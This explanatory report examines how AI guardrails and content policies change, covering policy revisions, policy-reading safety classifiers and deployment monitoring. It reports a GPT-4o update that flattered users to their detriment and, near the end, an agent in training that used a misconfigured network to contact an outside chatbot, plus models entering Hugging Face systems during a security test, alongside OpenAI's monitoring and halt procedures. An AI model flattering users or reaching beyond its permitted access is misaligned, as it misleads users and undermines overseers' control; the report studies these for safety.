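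Words that become slurs or stop being slurs cause more trouble. "Queer" was mainly an insult for much of the twentieth century, but Gallup's 2024 article lists it with "lesbian" and "gay" as something Americans call themselves. Removing the word from a filter's list of blocked words would not solve the problem, because some people still use it as an insult. The filter has to take into account who is speaking and to whom, which is impossible with a word list alone.

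Coded terms can appear far more quickly. Social media users write "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex" because they expect filters to hide the ordinary words. Our 15-year-old might type "seggs" into ChatGPT because they learned the word online, without meaning to evade anything. Filters help to drive the change they must keep up with, because each blocked word gives people a reason to invent another. Updating filters faster may shorten the life of each coded term, but it also leads people to invent the next one sooner.

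A fixed-category classifier, trained to recognise a set list of harms, learns from examples that people labelled at a particular time. Suppose it catches 95% of abuse written in the vocabulary of its training examples and 40% of abuse written in newer terms. If a tenth of abuse uses the newer terms, the classifier catches 89.5% overall. When that share reaches three tenths, it catches 78.5%, even though neither the classifier nor people's idea of abuse has changed. A classifier that reads a written policy can take account of a new term as soon as somebody notices the term and adds it to the policy.

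The natural way to measure this ageing is to build a filter on text from one period and test it, unchanged, on text from a later one. If accuracy falls, the cause may be new words, new topics, or stricter or looser standards among the people who labelled the later text. To isolate a change in values, researchers would have to ask new judges to label the old texts and compare their labels with the originals. There is only limited evidence that changing values, rather than changing vocabulary, make guardrails less accurate, and the case for this rests mostly on inference from opinion surveys.

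In 2006, 51% of Americans told Gallup that homosexual relations were morally wrong and 44% called them acceptable. The two sides were level at 48% in 2008, and by 2010 acceptance led by 52% to 43%. A developer building a classifier to flag stories that present immoral conduct as normal might have a representative panel of Americans label the training examples by majority vote. A 2006 panel would probably have flagged a story about a happy gay couple, and a 2010 panel would probably have passed the same story. A filter trained on the 2006 labels could keep reproducing them perfectly after opinion had shifted. Even a new panel's label would depend on whom the developer asked, since 60% of Republicans today call such relations wrong and 81% of Democrats call them acceptable.

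## What has made developers change their rules, and how quickly?

OpenAI once began withdrawing a faulty model update after four days, whereas public opinion on same-sex marriage took decades to change. But the fastest corrections since 2025 mostly enforced rules that companies already had, so their speed is weak evidence that developers can follow changing values. When companies wrote new rules or dropped old ones, lawsuits, product launches and competition usually explain the change at least as well as any shift in what people think is right.

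### Flattery that the rules already discouraged

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its replies were geared to pleasing users even at their expense. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had convinced it that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

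The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI did not need a new rule. The problem arose in training, when OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the score that had been limiting sycophancy.

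The checks before release had the same weakness. The new version did well in automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI ran before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because trial users liked it. Ratings and trials are an obvious way for a company to make its guardrails follow people's values, but by relying on them here, OpenAI moved away from values it had already written down. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, added that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

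On 2 May, eight days after the release began, OpenAI announced that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could now block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. That change in use was enough to make the old checks inadequate, even if people's opinion of flattery hadn't changed, because flattery does more damage when someone is asking whether to leave a marriage.

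Eighteen months later, OpenAI was still working on the problem. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's notices, lists an update of 29 October 2026 to make GPT-6 flatter users less. The update applied to people on the free and Go plans and those not signed in, while the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same.

A less famous rollback in June 2025 was prompted by automated monitoring rather than public anger. OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model, meant to improve the length of replies, less than a week after releasing it because the monitoring had detected more replies being flagged for their content. The company's one-sentence notice doesn't describe the flagged material, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was.

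### Grok and the edited photographs

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women and children so that they appeared naked or in sexual poses. Many did so on X, Musk's social network. As with GPT-4o, a rule already existed. The terms of service prohibited sexual images made without the subject's consent, according to the article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

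The company first limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, which the German broadcaster DW described as a way to stop anonymous abuse. About a week later, on 14 January, X's safety team announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) linked the decision to widespread criticism. LexisNexis reported that California's attorney general had opened an investigation and that several countries had blocked Grok or begun their own inquiries.

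X blocked the generation of new images of real people in bikinis or underwear only in places where such images were illegal, so the law clearly shaped that part of the policy. The limit on editing, by contrast, applied everywhere, including places where the law may not have required it. Fear of further investigations, lost business and public disgust may therefore all have contributed, but X did not distinguish between them.

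The announcement may also have come before the fix. The Washington Times (2026) noted that multiple reports suggested the editing still worked. If so, the date of the announcement would make the company's response look faster than it was.

### New rules for teenagers and people in distress

OpenAI took longer to change its rules for vulnerable users, and in one case it changed the model before the written rules. On 3 October 2025 it released a version of GPT-5 that it had trained, with guidance from mental health experts, to recognise signs of distress. It added related guidance to the Model Spec 24 days later, on 27 October. The update extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. It also added a section, among the Model Spec's hard rules, discouraging language that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

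The under-18 principles followed 52 days later, on 18 December. In them, OpenAI limited sexual roleplay and told the model to refuse to help teenagers conceal harm, to intervene early when it detected a credible risk, and to encourage teenagers to involve a parent or another trusted adult. By then OpenAI was under pressure from lawsuits and lawmakers, but it was also preparing to estimate users' ages. No single event marks the start of this pressure, so nobody can give an exact response time.

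OpenAI added detail to its rules on suitable relationships with teenagers on 18 August 2026, the day it launched ChatGPT for Teens. The timing suggests OpenAI scheduled the change to fit the launch, although worries about companion chatbots may have determined the rule's content.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once loosened a rule about minors. Its consumer terms excluded everyone under 18, but Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* expanded who could use its products, arguing that AI tools could greatly benefit younger people in uses such as tutoring and test preparation. The company's current policy has guidelines for other businesses' products that serve minors. Opening a new market could also have been a reason for the change, but the announcement mentions only the benefit to younger people.

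Rules on adult content differ so widely between companies that they cannot all reflect the same public standard. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids erotic chats for users of any age, while xAI gave Grok a "Spicy Mode". The companies may be serving different customers, or their leaders may disagree about what an AI system should do.

### Anthropic's ban on cruelty to Claude

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a rule that users must not engage in "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule took effect 35 days later, on 12 November. CBS News reported in *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* that the company meant it only for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. The rule exempted ordinary frustration, dark fiction, and testing and research.

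Some Claude models had been able to end conversations with persistently abusive users since 15 August 2025, 419 days before Anthropic announced its rule against cruelty to Claude. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) quotes the company's explanation at the time that it did not know whether Claude had moral status but wanted precautions that were easy to take in case it did. Ending the conversation remains the main way Anthropic enforces the rule. The general terms of the Usage Policy also let it warn, suspend or remove users who violate the policy, though Anthropic did not threaten this for cruelty in the announcement.

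A more recent event might have prompted the ban. In late September a project called the AI Torture Chamber attracted wide attention by altering the internal activity of openly available models until they produced statements of suffering. On 29 September a post on X urged people to mass-report the project to GitHub, which hosted it. Anthropic announced its ban nine days later without mentioning the project.

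The project probably did not cause the ban. Its author had not used Claude, and a rule written in response to it would be unlikely to have exempted research. The ban was also part of an annual revision covering elections, weapons and surveillance, and the company had probably been drafting that revision for more than nine days. The project may still have affected the final wording or the decision to go ahead.

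Anthropic's reasons are also uncertain. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, noted that the new policy did not explicitly mention the welfare of models and that Anthropic had not immediately responded to a request for comment. The company listed the ban alongside bans on bullying people and glorifying cruelty to animals. This is consistent with concern for Claude, but also with concern about what habitual cruelty does to the person who practises it. Jackson Stakeman, a manager at the AI services firm Sparq, told AFP that such systems reflect what people put into them, and thought this was reason enough for the change.

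### A rule loosened under competition

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, several times in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the policy sets thresholds at which the company must add security and other protections. The thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Hardly anyone's opinion of biological weapons has changed in recent years, so one might expect such a policy to change only as models and protections improve.

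In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its safety commitments. TBPN Digest's news summary *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development whenever its own reviews classified a model as dangerous, and could release models comparable to those its competitors had already deployed. Anthropic cited competition and the lack of federal regulation. A company can therefore weaken a guardrail even when everyone involved still thinks the danger is just as serious.

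Microsoft has published rules before using them to train models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft from September that puts human control above a model's capability and the completion of its task. Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Critics can therefore object before the rules affect a product, although Microsoft will decide which objections to accept.

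### How much of this can outsiders check?

OpenAI keeps the most detailed public record. OpenAI's GitHub page holds the source text of the Model Spec and an archive of every released version since the second, from 12 February 2025. The company put that version in the public domain, and explained in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would no longer write a blog post about each update. Its release notes describe five later revisions:

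| Date | Days since the previous revision listed | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | – | Principles for agents; clearer marking of rules that nobody can override; safe completion in place of refusal |
| 27 October 2025 | 45 | Delusions and mania; emotional reliance on a chatbot |
| 18 December 2025 | 52 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | 243 | Relationships with teenagers; false premises; the model's own limits |
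| 29 October 2026 | 72 | Whole text reorganised around five values; most detailed style guidance removed |

The five values in the latest version are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Readers can compare the old and new texts word by word in an archive, but this is less useful after a reorganisation, when most of the differences may be in arrangement. In the release note, OpenAI says it adjusted some default behaviours but does not list them, and it refers readers to a separate post for the reasons.

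Anthropic also keeps old rules online. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) now carries a notice that a newer version has replaced it, and a link to the version that preceded it. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) cited user feedback, product changes, regulatory developments and enforcement priorities as reasons for that year's revision. These are all plausible, but because they are combined in one sentence, it is hard to tell which of them produced a particular change.

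*Claude's constitution*, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, has changed more drastically. The January 2026 version replaced a set of principles from 2023 with a much longer explanation of the company's reasoning.

Even a complete archive of published rules could miss some changes. Anthropic's Usage Policy allows the company to agree on different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and those restrictions could change without any change to the public text.

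### Did anyone's values change?

The table below compares the main cases. Where a case has no clear starting date, the elapsed time runs between the nearest events with clear dates.

| Change | Rule before | Likely trigger | Elapsed days | Who decided | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update withdrawn, April 2025 | Model Spec discouraged flattery | User feedback and internal monitoring | 4, from first release to start of rollback | OpenAI | Same rule, stricter launch checks |
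| o4-mini version withdrawn, June 2025 | Existing content rules | Automated monitoring | Under 7, from release to rollback | OpenAI | Same rule |
| Under-18 principles, December 2025 | Rules for all ages, with some protections for teenagers | Lawsuits, political pressure, expert advice and product plans | 52, from the rules on emotional reliance | OpenAI, after outside review | Stricter |
| Limits on Grok's images, January 2026 | Terms banned non-consensual sexual images | Public anger and investigations | About 7, from first limit to wider limit | xAI and X | Stricter |
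| Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Pause development of models judged dangerous | Competition and lack of regulation | No dated trigger | Anthropic | Looser |
| Ban on cruelty to Claude, October 2026 | No such ban | Unknown | 419 from the first enforcement tool; 9 from the Torture Chamber protest | Anthropic | Stricter |

To attribute any of these changes to a shift in public values, we would want evidence that people's views had changed before the rule did, and some reason to think the company would have acted without an incident or a lawsuit. No case clearly meets both conditions. Most people presumably objected to digitally undressing strangers in photographs long before Grok could do it. Grok made this easy, and the existing ban failed to prevent it.

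The rules for teenagers are harder to classify, because a new view of what companies owe children and new evidence of harm would lead to the same complaints and possibly the same rules. Surveys that asked the same questions before and after the lawsuits could help separate these two causes, though lawsuits can also change people's minds.

Anthropic's ban comes closest to reflecting a change in values, but those values may be mainly the company's own. Anthropic had treated the possible welfare of its models as a serious question for over a year. Many people outside the company disagree. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, wrote in September that AI systems do not suffer and that giving them moral protections would be "a recipe for disaster". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reported a backlash over whether software should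 be treated like a person. The rule will look early if public opinion moves towards Anthropic's view. Otherwise, the company will have imposed a minority's moral caution on everyone who uses Claude, though the ban covers so little that the burden is small.

### When public anger sets the timetable

The GPT-4o timetable is a poor guide to how long a response to moral change would take. OpenAI corrected a dangerous mistake in four days, which is quick and what most users would want, but it had introduced the problem only four days earlier and still had a working version to restore. A company responding to values people have only just adopted has no earlier model that reflects them, so it has to go through the whole update cycle.

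OpenAI already revises its written policy often enough to follow slow changes in opinion. The longest gap between revisions in its recent record is 243 days. Opinion on same-sex marriage moved 1.7 points a year. If opinion on another question moved that fast and OpenAI ran consecutive 243-day revision cycles, its policy would never be more than about 2.3 points behind, provided OpenAI looked for the shift every time. Its release notes give little sign that it looks. They mention new agents, mental health, teenagers and, in September 2025, suggestions from a public consultation, but no measured change in public opinion.

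Some faults are also less likely than others to cause public anger. The people in Grok's edited photographs could see what had happened to them, and regulators had laws to apply. GPT-4o's flattery appeared in so many conversations at once that OpenAI noticed it in a weekend. A 15-year-old who gets an evasive answer about contraception is unlikely to complain publicly. If values moved towards franker answers, chatbots could give thousands of such evasive answers for years without causing a scandal. The o4-mini case shows that a company can find a fault before the public does, but only if its monitoring measures that kind of fault.

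## Can a guardrail be updated by rewriting its policy?

To change a rule, a company can retrain the model, retrain a filter, or edit the written policy that a filter applies. Editing the policy is by far the quickest option and can take minutes. But the filter may misapply a new rule or keep enforcing a deleted one, and no filter can make a chatbot answer when its own training leads it to refuse.

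### Three ways to put a rule into force

Retraining the model changes what it tends to write. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company's main reasoning models learn its safety policies directly in training and then reason about what is safe, a method it calls deliberative alignment. The announcement doesn't give the cost or duration of this training. Training can lag months behind the written policy, as may have happened with the under-18 principles. Retraining can also have unintended effects, as when an update made GPT-4o flatter users.

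A fixed-category classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and is not given the policy. When the policy changes, some of the labels become wrong, so people have to correct them and train the classifier again. However, the classifier is fast and cheap to run.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is an early policy-reading classifier. It reasons in words about how the policy applies to a conversation before giving a verdict, so a developer can change the rule by editing the policy. OpenAI had already built an internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model for matching human experts' judgements. The company often launches a product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks.

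This flexibility takes a lot of computing power, and in some cases OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of a launch's total to safety reasoning. To save time and money, the company uses small classifiers to pick out the conversations worth checking, and sometimes runs the check while the user is reading the reply. It also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger version did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller for 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner.

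| Method | Work after a rule changes | Cost of each check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Prepare new training material, retrain and retest | None | Slow, and other behaviour may change |
| Retrain a fixed-category classifier | Relabel examples and retrain | Low | Learns the policy only indirectly |
| Edit the text for a policy-reading classifier | Rewrite and test | High | May misread the text |

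Filters are better suited to tightening rules than to loosening them, because they can only stop or flag a reply. If a developer bans romantic language with teenagers, an edited filter can block it the same day, though the teenager may get a bare refusal until the model learns to write something better. If parents come to want franker answers about contraception, the developer could edit the filter just as quickly, but the 15-year-old would still get an evasive answer because the model would still write one.

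Writing an effective policy takes skill. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy define its terms, describe both what violates it and what doesn't, and give short examples close to the boundary. The guide also advises avoiding words like "generally" and stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words, although the model can handle about 10,000 tokens. Adding more policies to the same prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. A developer who responds to every complaint by adding a clause may therefore make the older clauses less reliable.

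### Speed, and what happens when a rule is deleted

Filters take longer to give a verdict when they reason first. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) timed several filters on two sets of policy tests. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, took 238 milliseconds on average. A version that first reasoned in words took 8,383 milliseconds, a long wait for a chatbot to start replying. The reasoning raised its F1 score from 0.49 to 0.65. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a filter misses violations or flags innocent text.

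Their own filter, Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), does most of its reasoning without words. They trained it to compress written reasoning into ten internal steps, four to work out what the user wants and six to find the relevant rules. It then writes only a verdict and the numbers of any broken rules. LPG took 748 milliseconds on average and was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 71.1% for the slow version of Qwen3-4B.

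Most of LPG's advantage came from GuardSet-X, a test that resembled its training data, where it scored 96.9% and the specialised filter DynaGuard-8B scored 81.7%. On the other test, which included shuffled and deleted rules, LPG scored 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8%. LPG's speed also makes its mistakes harder to investigate, since a developer can see which rule it cited but not how it chose that rule. Written reasoning gives developers more evidence, though OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy it was given.

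Li and colleagues also tested three existing filters with a simple policy edit. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 82% of cases and the ordinary version in 64%. DynaGuard-8B, the only one of the three built for this job, switched in 36%. The filters were probably relying on ideas of harm from their training as well as on the policy they were given. If a developer lifted a ban on a reclaimed insult, the filter might still block it.

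The order of a policy's rules can also affect a guardrail's accuracy. When Li and colleagues reordered the rules in a policy without changing their wording, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%.

### SafePyramid

Real policies also contain exceptions, conditions and terms that an organisation has invented. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) tests how well models handle these. It has 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including privacy, fraud and sexual content, each paired with three policies. The 3,000 policies contain 61,699 distinct rules. For each policy, the model must list every rule that the chatbot broke in the conversation.

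Even the easiest policies, which have about 16 rules that apply independently, can be difficult to apply. In one conversation, the chatbot said that "some might argue" an AI deserved credit for writing much of a paper, but added that most guidelines did not allow an AI to be a co-author. GPT-5.5 wrongly reported the chatbot for suggesting that an AI could be a co-author.

At the second level, policies average about 29 rules and include exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten one. At the third, policies have about 33 rules and belong to fictional regulatory systems with their own vocabulary. For example, one policy has rules for conversations in "Lapsed Standing", which begins when the chatbot has given ready-to-use technical material and the user has disclosed that their organisation lacks the required authorisation. The invented terms imitate rules written after a model's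 training, so that the model cannot rely on what it already knows.

These are the shares of cases in which each model found the exact set of broken rules:

| Model | Single rules | Rules with exceptions | Unfamiliar frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
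| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, which gives partial credit for near misses, but Claude Opus 4.7 found the exact set more often at two of the three levels. The figures exclude cases that a model refused to judge, which would also be failures in a working filter and made up 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5.

An exact match is much harder than a verdict of safe or unsafe, because the filter has to be right about every rule in the policy. The average conversation broke about six rules, so a filter could miss five of them and still correctly call the conversation unsafe. If a filter judges each of 16 rules correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of an exact match is *p*¹⁶, so a score of 54% corresponds to a *p* of about 96%.

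The same calculation helps explain why scores fall from level to level. At that accuracy per rule, longer policies alone would reduce exact matches to about 33% at the second level and 28% at the third. GPT-5.5 scored 35.3% at the second level, so the extra rules could account for the whole drop, although exceptions became the largest source of errors for most models. At the third level it scored only 12.9%, less than half the score expected from length alone, so unfamiliar terms evidently caused additional errors.

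Zhang and colleagues also scored the models more leniently. For a conversation with six broken rules, the most lenient threshold in their overall score accepts a list with up to one rule missing and one wrongly added. GPT-5.5 met it in 89.9%, 81.9% and 60.2% of cases at the three levels. A nearly correct list may be good enough for deciding whether to block a reply, but it is less helpful to a developer who has just changed one rule, because the filter could get that rule wrong.

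gpt-oss-safeguard did much better on rules with exceptions when it checked one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out. Its main difficulty with these rules seems to have been keeping track of the whole policy. But checking this way means a 29-rule policy needs 29 checks per conversation. Extra reasoning also helped with complicated policies. GPT-5.5 scored 14.5 points higher overall on unfamiliar frameworks at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, while its score on single rules hardly changed.

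Some of the errors may come from the test itself. AI models wrote the conversations and policies and decided the correct answers by majority vote. Human experts checked only a random sample, and agreed with the models more than 90% of the time. Nobody measured how trained people would do on the same task, so there is no human score to compare with the 35%. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may do better.

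### How an exception goes wrong

Suppose a chatbot's policy contains this rule:

*Rule 1. The chatbot must not describe sexual acts to a user under 18.*

A doctor points out that this blocks useful advice about condoms, so the developer adds an exception:

*Rule 2. If the conversation is only about health, Rule 1 does not apply. Instead, the chatbot must use clinical language and say where the user can get confidential advice. Failing to do either breaks Rule 2.*

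Our 15-year-old asks how to use a condom, and the chatbot explains in clinical terms and suggests a local clinic. The filter might have blocked this answer under the old policy but should allow it under the new one. Another teenager asks the same question and gets the same answer, but then asks for an erotic story, and the chatbot writes one. The conversation is no longer only about health, so the exception does not apply and the story breaks Rule 1.

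A filter that reacts to the word "condom" but misses the word "only" would wrongly apply the exception, waiving Rule 1 and judging the chatbot by Rule 2. It might then report the wrong violation, or find none because the chatbot had used clinical language and mentioned a clinic earlier. The old policy had no exception to misapply and would probably have caught the story, so the edit would have caused an error in a kind of conversation it was never meant to affect.

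GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake in SafePyramid, in a conversation about moderating videos of exorcisms. One exception applied only if the user asked exclusively about how to balance religious freedom against child welfare. The user asked about that once, but also asked for detailed moderation criteria. GPT-5.5 applied the exception because of that one question and reported the chatbot for breaking the substitute requirement. The rest of its list was correct. Applying an exception when its conditions weren't met was GPT-5.5's most common error with exceptions, making up 43% of those that Zhang and colleagues sampled.

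The developer could make Rule 2 clearer by replacing "only about health" with a test for each reply, such as "if the reply answers a question about health". The clinical answer would then qualify, but the story would not. Adding both conversations to the policy as examples would help too.

### Adapting to different laws

A company operating in several countries might hope to use one filter everywhere and give it each country's rules as text. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 17 regulatory documents covering 13 jurisdictions. It uses GPT-5 to extract rules from each document in its original language, then generates requests that break or respect those rules. Many look like routine professional or bureaucratic business.

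On these disguised requests, ten fixed-category filters had F1 scores between 0 and 0.47. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.84, and BabelGuard-7B, a policy-reading filter that Zhao and colleagues had trained on similar data, scored 0.90. However, the policy-reading filters were given the relevant rule with each request. In real use they would have to find it among many others, which SafePyramid shows is difficult. Some rules also covered matters outside ordinary harm categories, such as human oversight of AI systems. Fixed categories can still work well for the harms their designers had in mind. On six older tests, two of the fixed-category filters averaged 0.76 and 0.77, compared with 0.71 for gpt-oss-safeguard.

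Both policy-reading filters did worse on chatbot replies than on users' requests. Even when given the relevant rule, gpt-oss-safeguard found 44% of the unsafe replies and BabelGuard-7B found 49%.

Someone also has to keep the legal text current. The documents include drafts and guidelines as well as laws in force. One is Executive Order 14110, an American order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A filter that enforced its rules would be applying a policy the government had withdrawn. Zhao and colleagues distinguish amending a familiar set of rules from moving to an entirely new legal system, which they describe as an open problem.

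### Learning rules from complaints

Some policy edits can be automated. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a stronger model turns users' reports of mistakes into general rules at the end of each day, without retraining the filter. One such rule allows professionals in confidential roles to share public information. When similar cases have opposite correct answers, the system adds narrower rules to separate them.

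The system uses a general rule only if there is at least a 95% chance that the rule's reliability is above 0.55. It starts by treating every level of reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *s* reports that support the rule and *c* that contradict it, the estimate of its reliability follows a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution. If no reports contradict the rule, its reliability has a 95% chance of exceeding 0.05 raised to the power 1/(*s* + 1). This value is 0.549 after four supporting reports, just short of the threshold, and 0.607 after five. A rule with one contradicting report needs about seven supporting reports.

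In simulations lasting five to ten days, Kim and colleagues raised a small model's average F1 from 0.818 to 0.962. With 20% of the reports wrong, the model still reached 0.917, but only 0.854 without the evidence threshold. This is encouraging for routine corrections, but the errors were random, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be biased or connected to one another. Five people acting together could supply as much evidence for a bad rule as five who had each noticed the same fault. The simulation also gave the system its mistakes every evening, while real users report only some, and a teenager who gets a forbidden story has little reason to complain.

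### Making an edit safely

Editing a policy is so easy that a developer may be tempted to skip the tests it would run on a retrained model. It should at least record each version's text, the order of its rules, the model that reads them and that model's reasoning setting, since changing any of these can change the verdicts. It should also record who approved the edit and why. A system like LiSA, which rebuilds its rules from new reports, needs a saved copy of every rebuild. OpenAI's guide describes a tool, Osprey, that logs the policy category and the filter's stated reason for each verdict, making it easier to trace a bad decision to a particular clause.

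The developer then needs two sets of test conversations: cases the edit should change, such as the question about condoms, and cases it should leave alone, such as the erotic story. Running both sets with the rules in several orders would expose the weakness Li and colleagues found. If the edit deletes a rule, the tests should confirm that the filter has stopped enforcing it.

An edit can pass these tests and still cause many errors in a large service. If it causes none in 1,000 randomly chosen old conversations, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 300,000 errors daily.

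Developers should therefore release a new policy in stages. They can first run it silently beside the old one on live conversations, using only the old one to block content. Reviewers then need to read only a sample of the cases where the verdicts differ. After that, the new policy can take over for a small share of users, and then for everyone. OpenAI points out that developers can also compare alternative definitions directly on live users. With rules that protect teenagers, such an experiment would protect some of them less than others, which is a good reason to do as much testing as possible in the silent stage.

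If an edit causes problems, the old text can be restored in minutes, provided someone has kept it and has the authority to act. The team should decide in advance when to do this, for instance if the number of blocked health questions doubles. If the edit was made to comply with a new law, restoring the old text might be illegal, so the developer needs another fallback, such as sending the affected conversations to human reviewers.

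## What does continuous monitoring require?

A developer can restore an old policy in minutes, but only after somebody notices the new one is going wrong. Continuous monitoring is regular measurement of how a deployed system behaves and how people use it, tied to a duty to act on the results. Without that duty, a developer can collect records for years and change nothing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for NIST by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), draws on 87 papers and on workshops with more than 250 participants. It lists among the field's open questions one that a participant raised, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

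### From a log to a decision

To check that a deployed chatbot will explain condoms to a 15-year-old but won't write an erotic story, the developer has to record the conversation, the user's estimated age group, the filter's decision, the policy clause cited for it and the policy version in force at the time. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) replaced the October 2025 version on 20 November 2026. Without a record of the version, a reviewer may apply the new policy to an old conversation and report a violation that never happened.

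Nobody can read everything, so the developer reviews a sample. A random sample shows how common something is, while a targeted sample, chosen by automatic flags, is better for finding rare violations. Human reviewers then separate the real violations from the false alarms.

Monitoring also requires thresholds for action. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted "deviation thresholds", which make sense only once a developer knows what is normal. If a filter usually blocks 2% of teenagers' health questions, the developer might investigate at 4% and restore the old policy at 6%. Some violations call for action after a single case, such as a sexual conversation with a child.

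Somebody on duty must have the authority to act when a threshold is crossed, including at weekends. An incident report should then record what happened, how many people it affected and what the developer changed. Incident reporting outside companies is disorganised. Rao and colleagues found that public databases each use their own criteria, that news coverage strongly affects which incidents they contain, and that there is no central body to report to.

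### OpenAI's monitoring in practice

OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. It had expanded its monitoring after the breach in July, when its models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools.

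OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of monitoring for internal use: probes read the model's internal activity, a second model reviews its behaviour, an AI agent and further automated checks investigate, and people respond. Maundrill's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed the system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing.

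On 20 September, an agent in training used a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. Most of the delay came after the person had started checking. OpenAI's Control Room system can now halt a research model within 35 seconds of an instruction, but somebody must be ready to give that instruction.

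After releasing a model, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search across accounts for cyberattacks, work on biological weapons, attempts to copy its models, and misbehaviour by the models. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident. If staff disagree, an internal Safety Advisory Group settles the matter, so the company still decides what the public learns about its failures.

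### Why most flags are wrong

Because violations are rare, most of even a good detector's flags are wrong. If one in 10,000 conversations breaks the policy, 10 million conversations include 1,000 violations and 9,999,000 innocent conversations. A detector that catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the innocent conversations produces 950 correct flags and 49,995 false alarms, so under 2% of its flags are correct.

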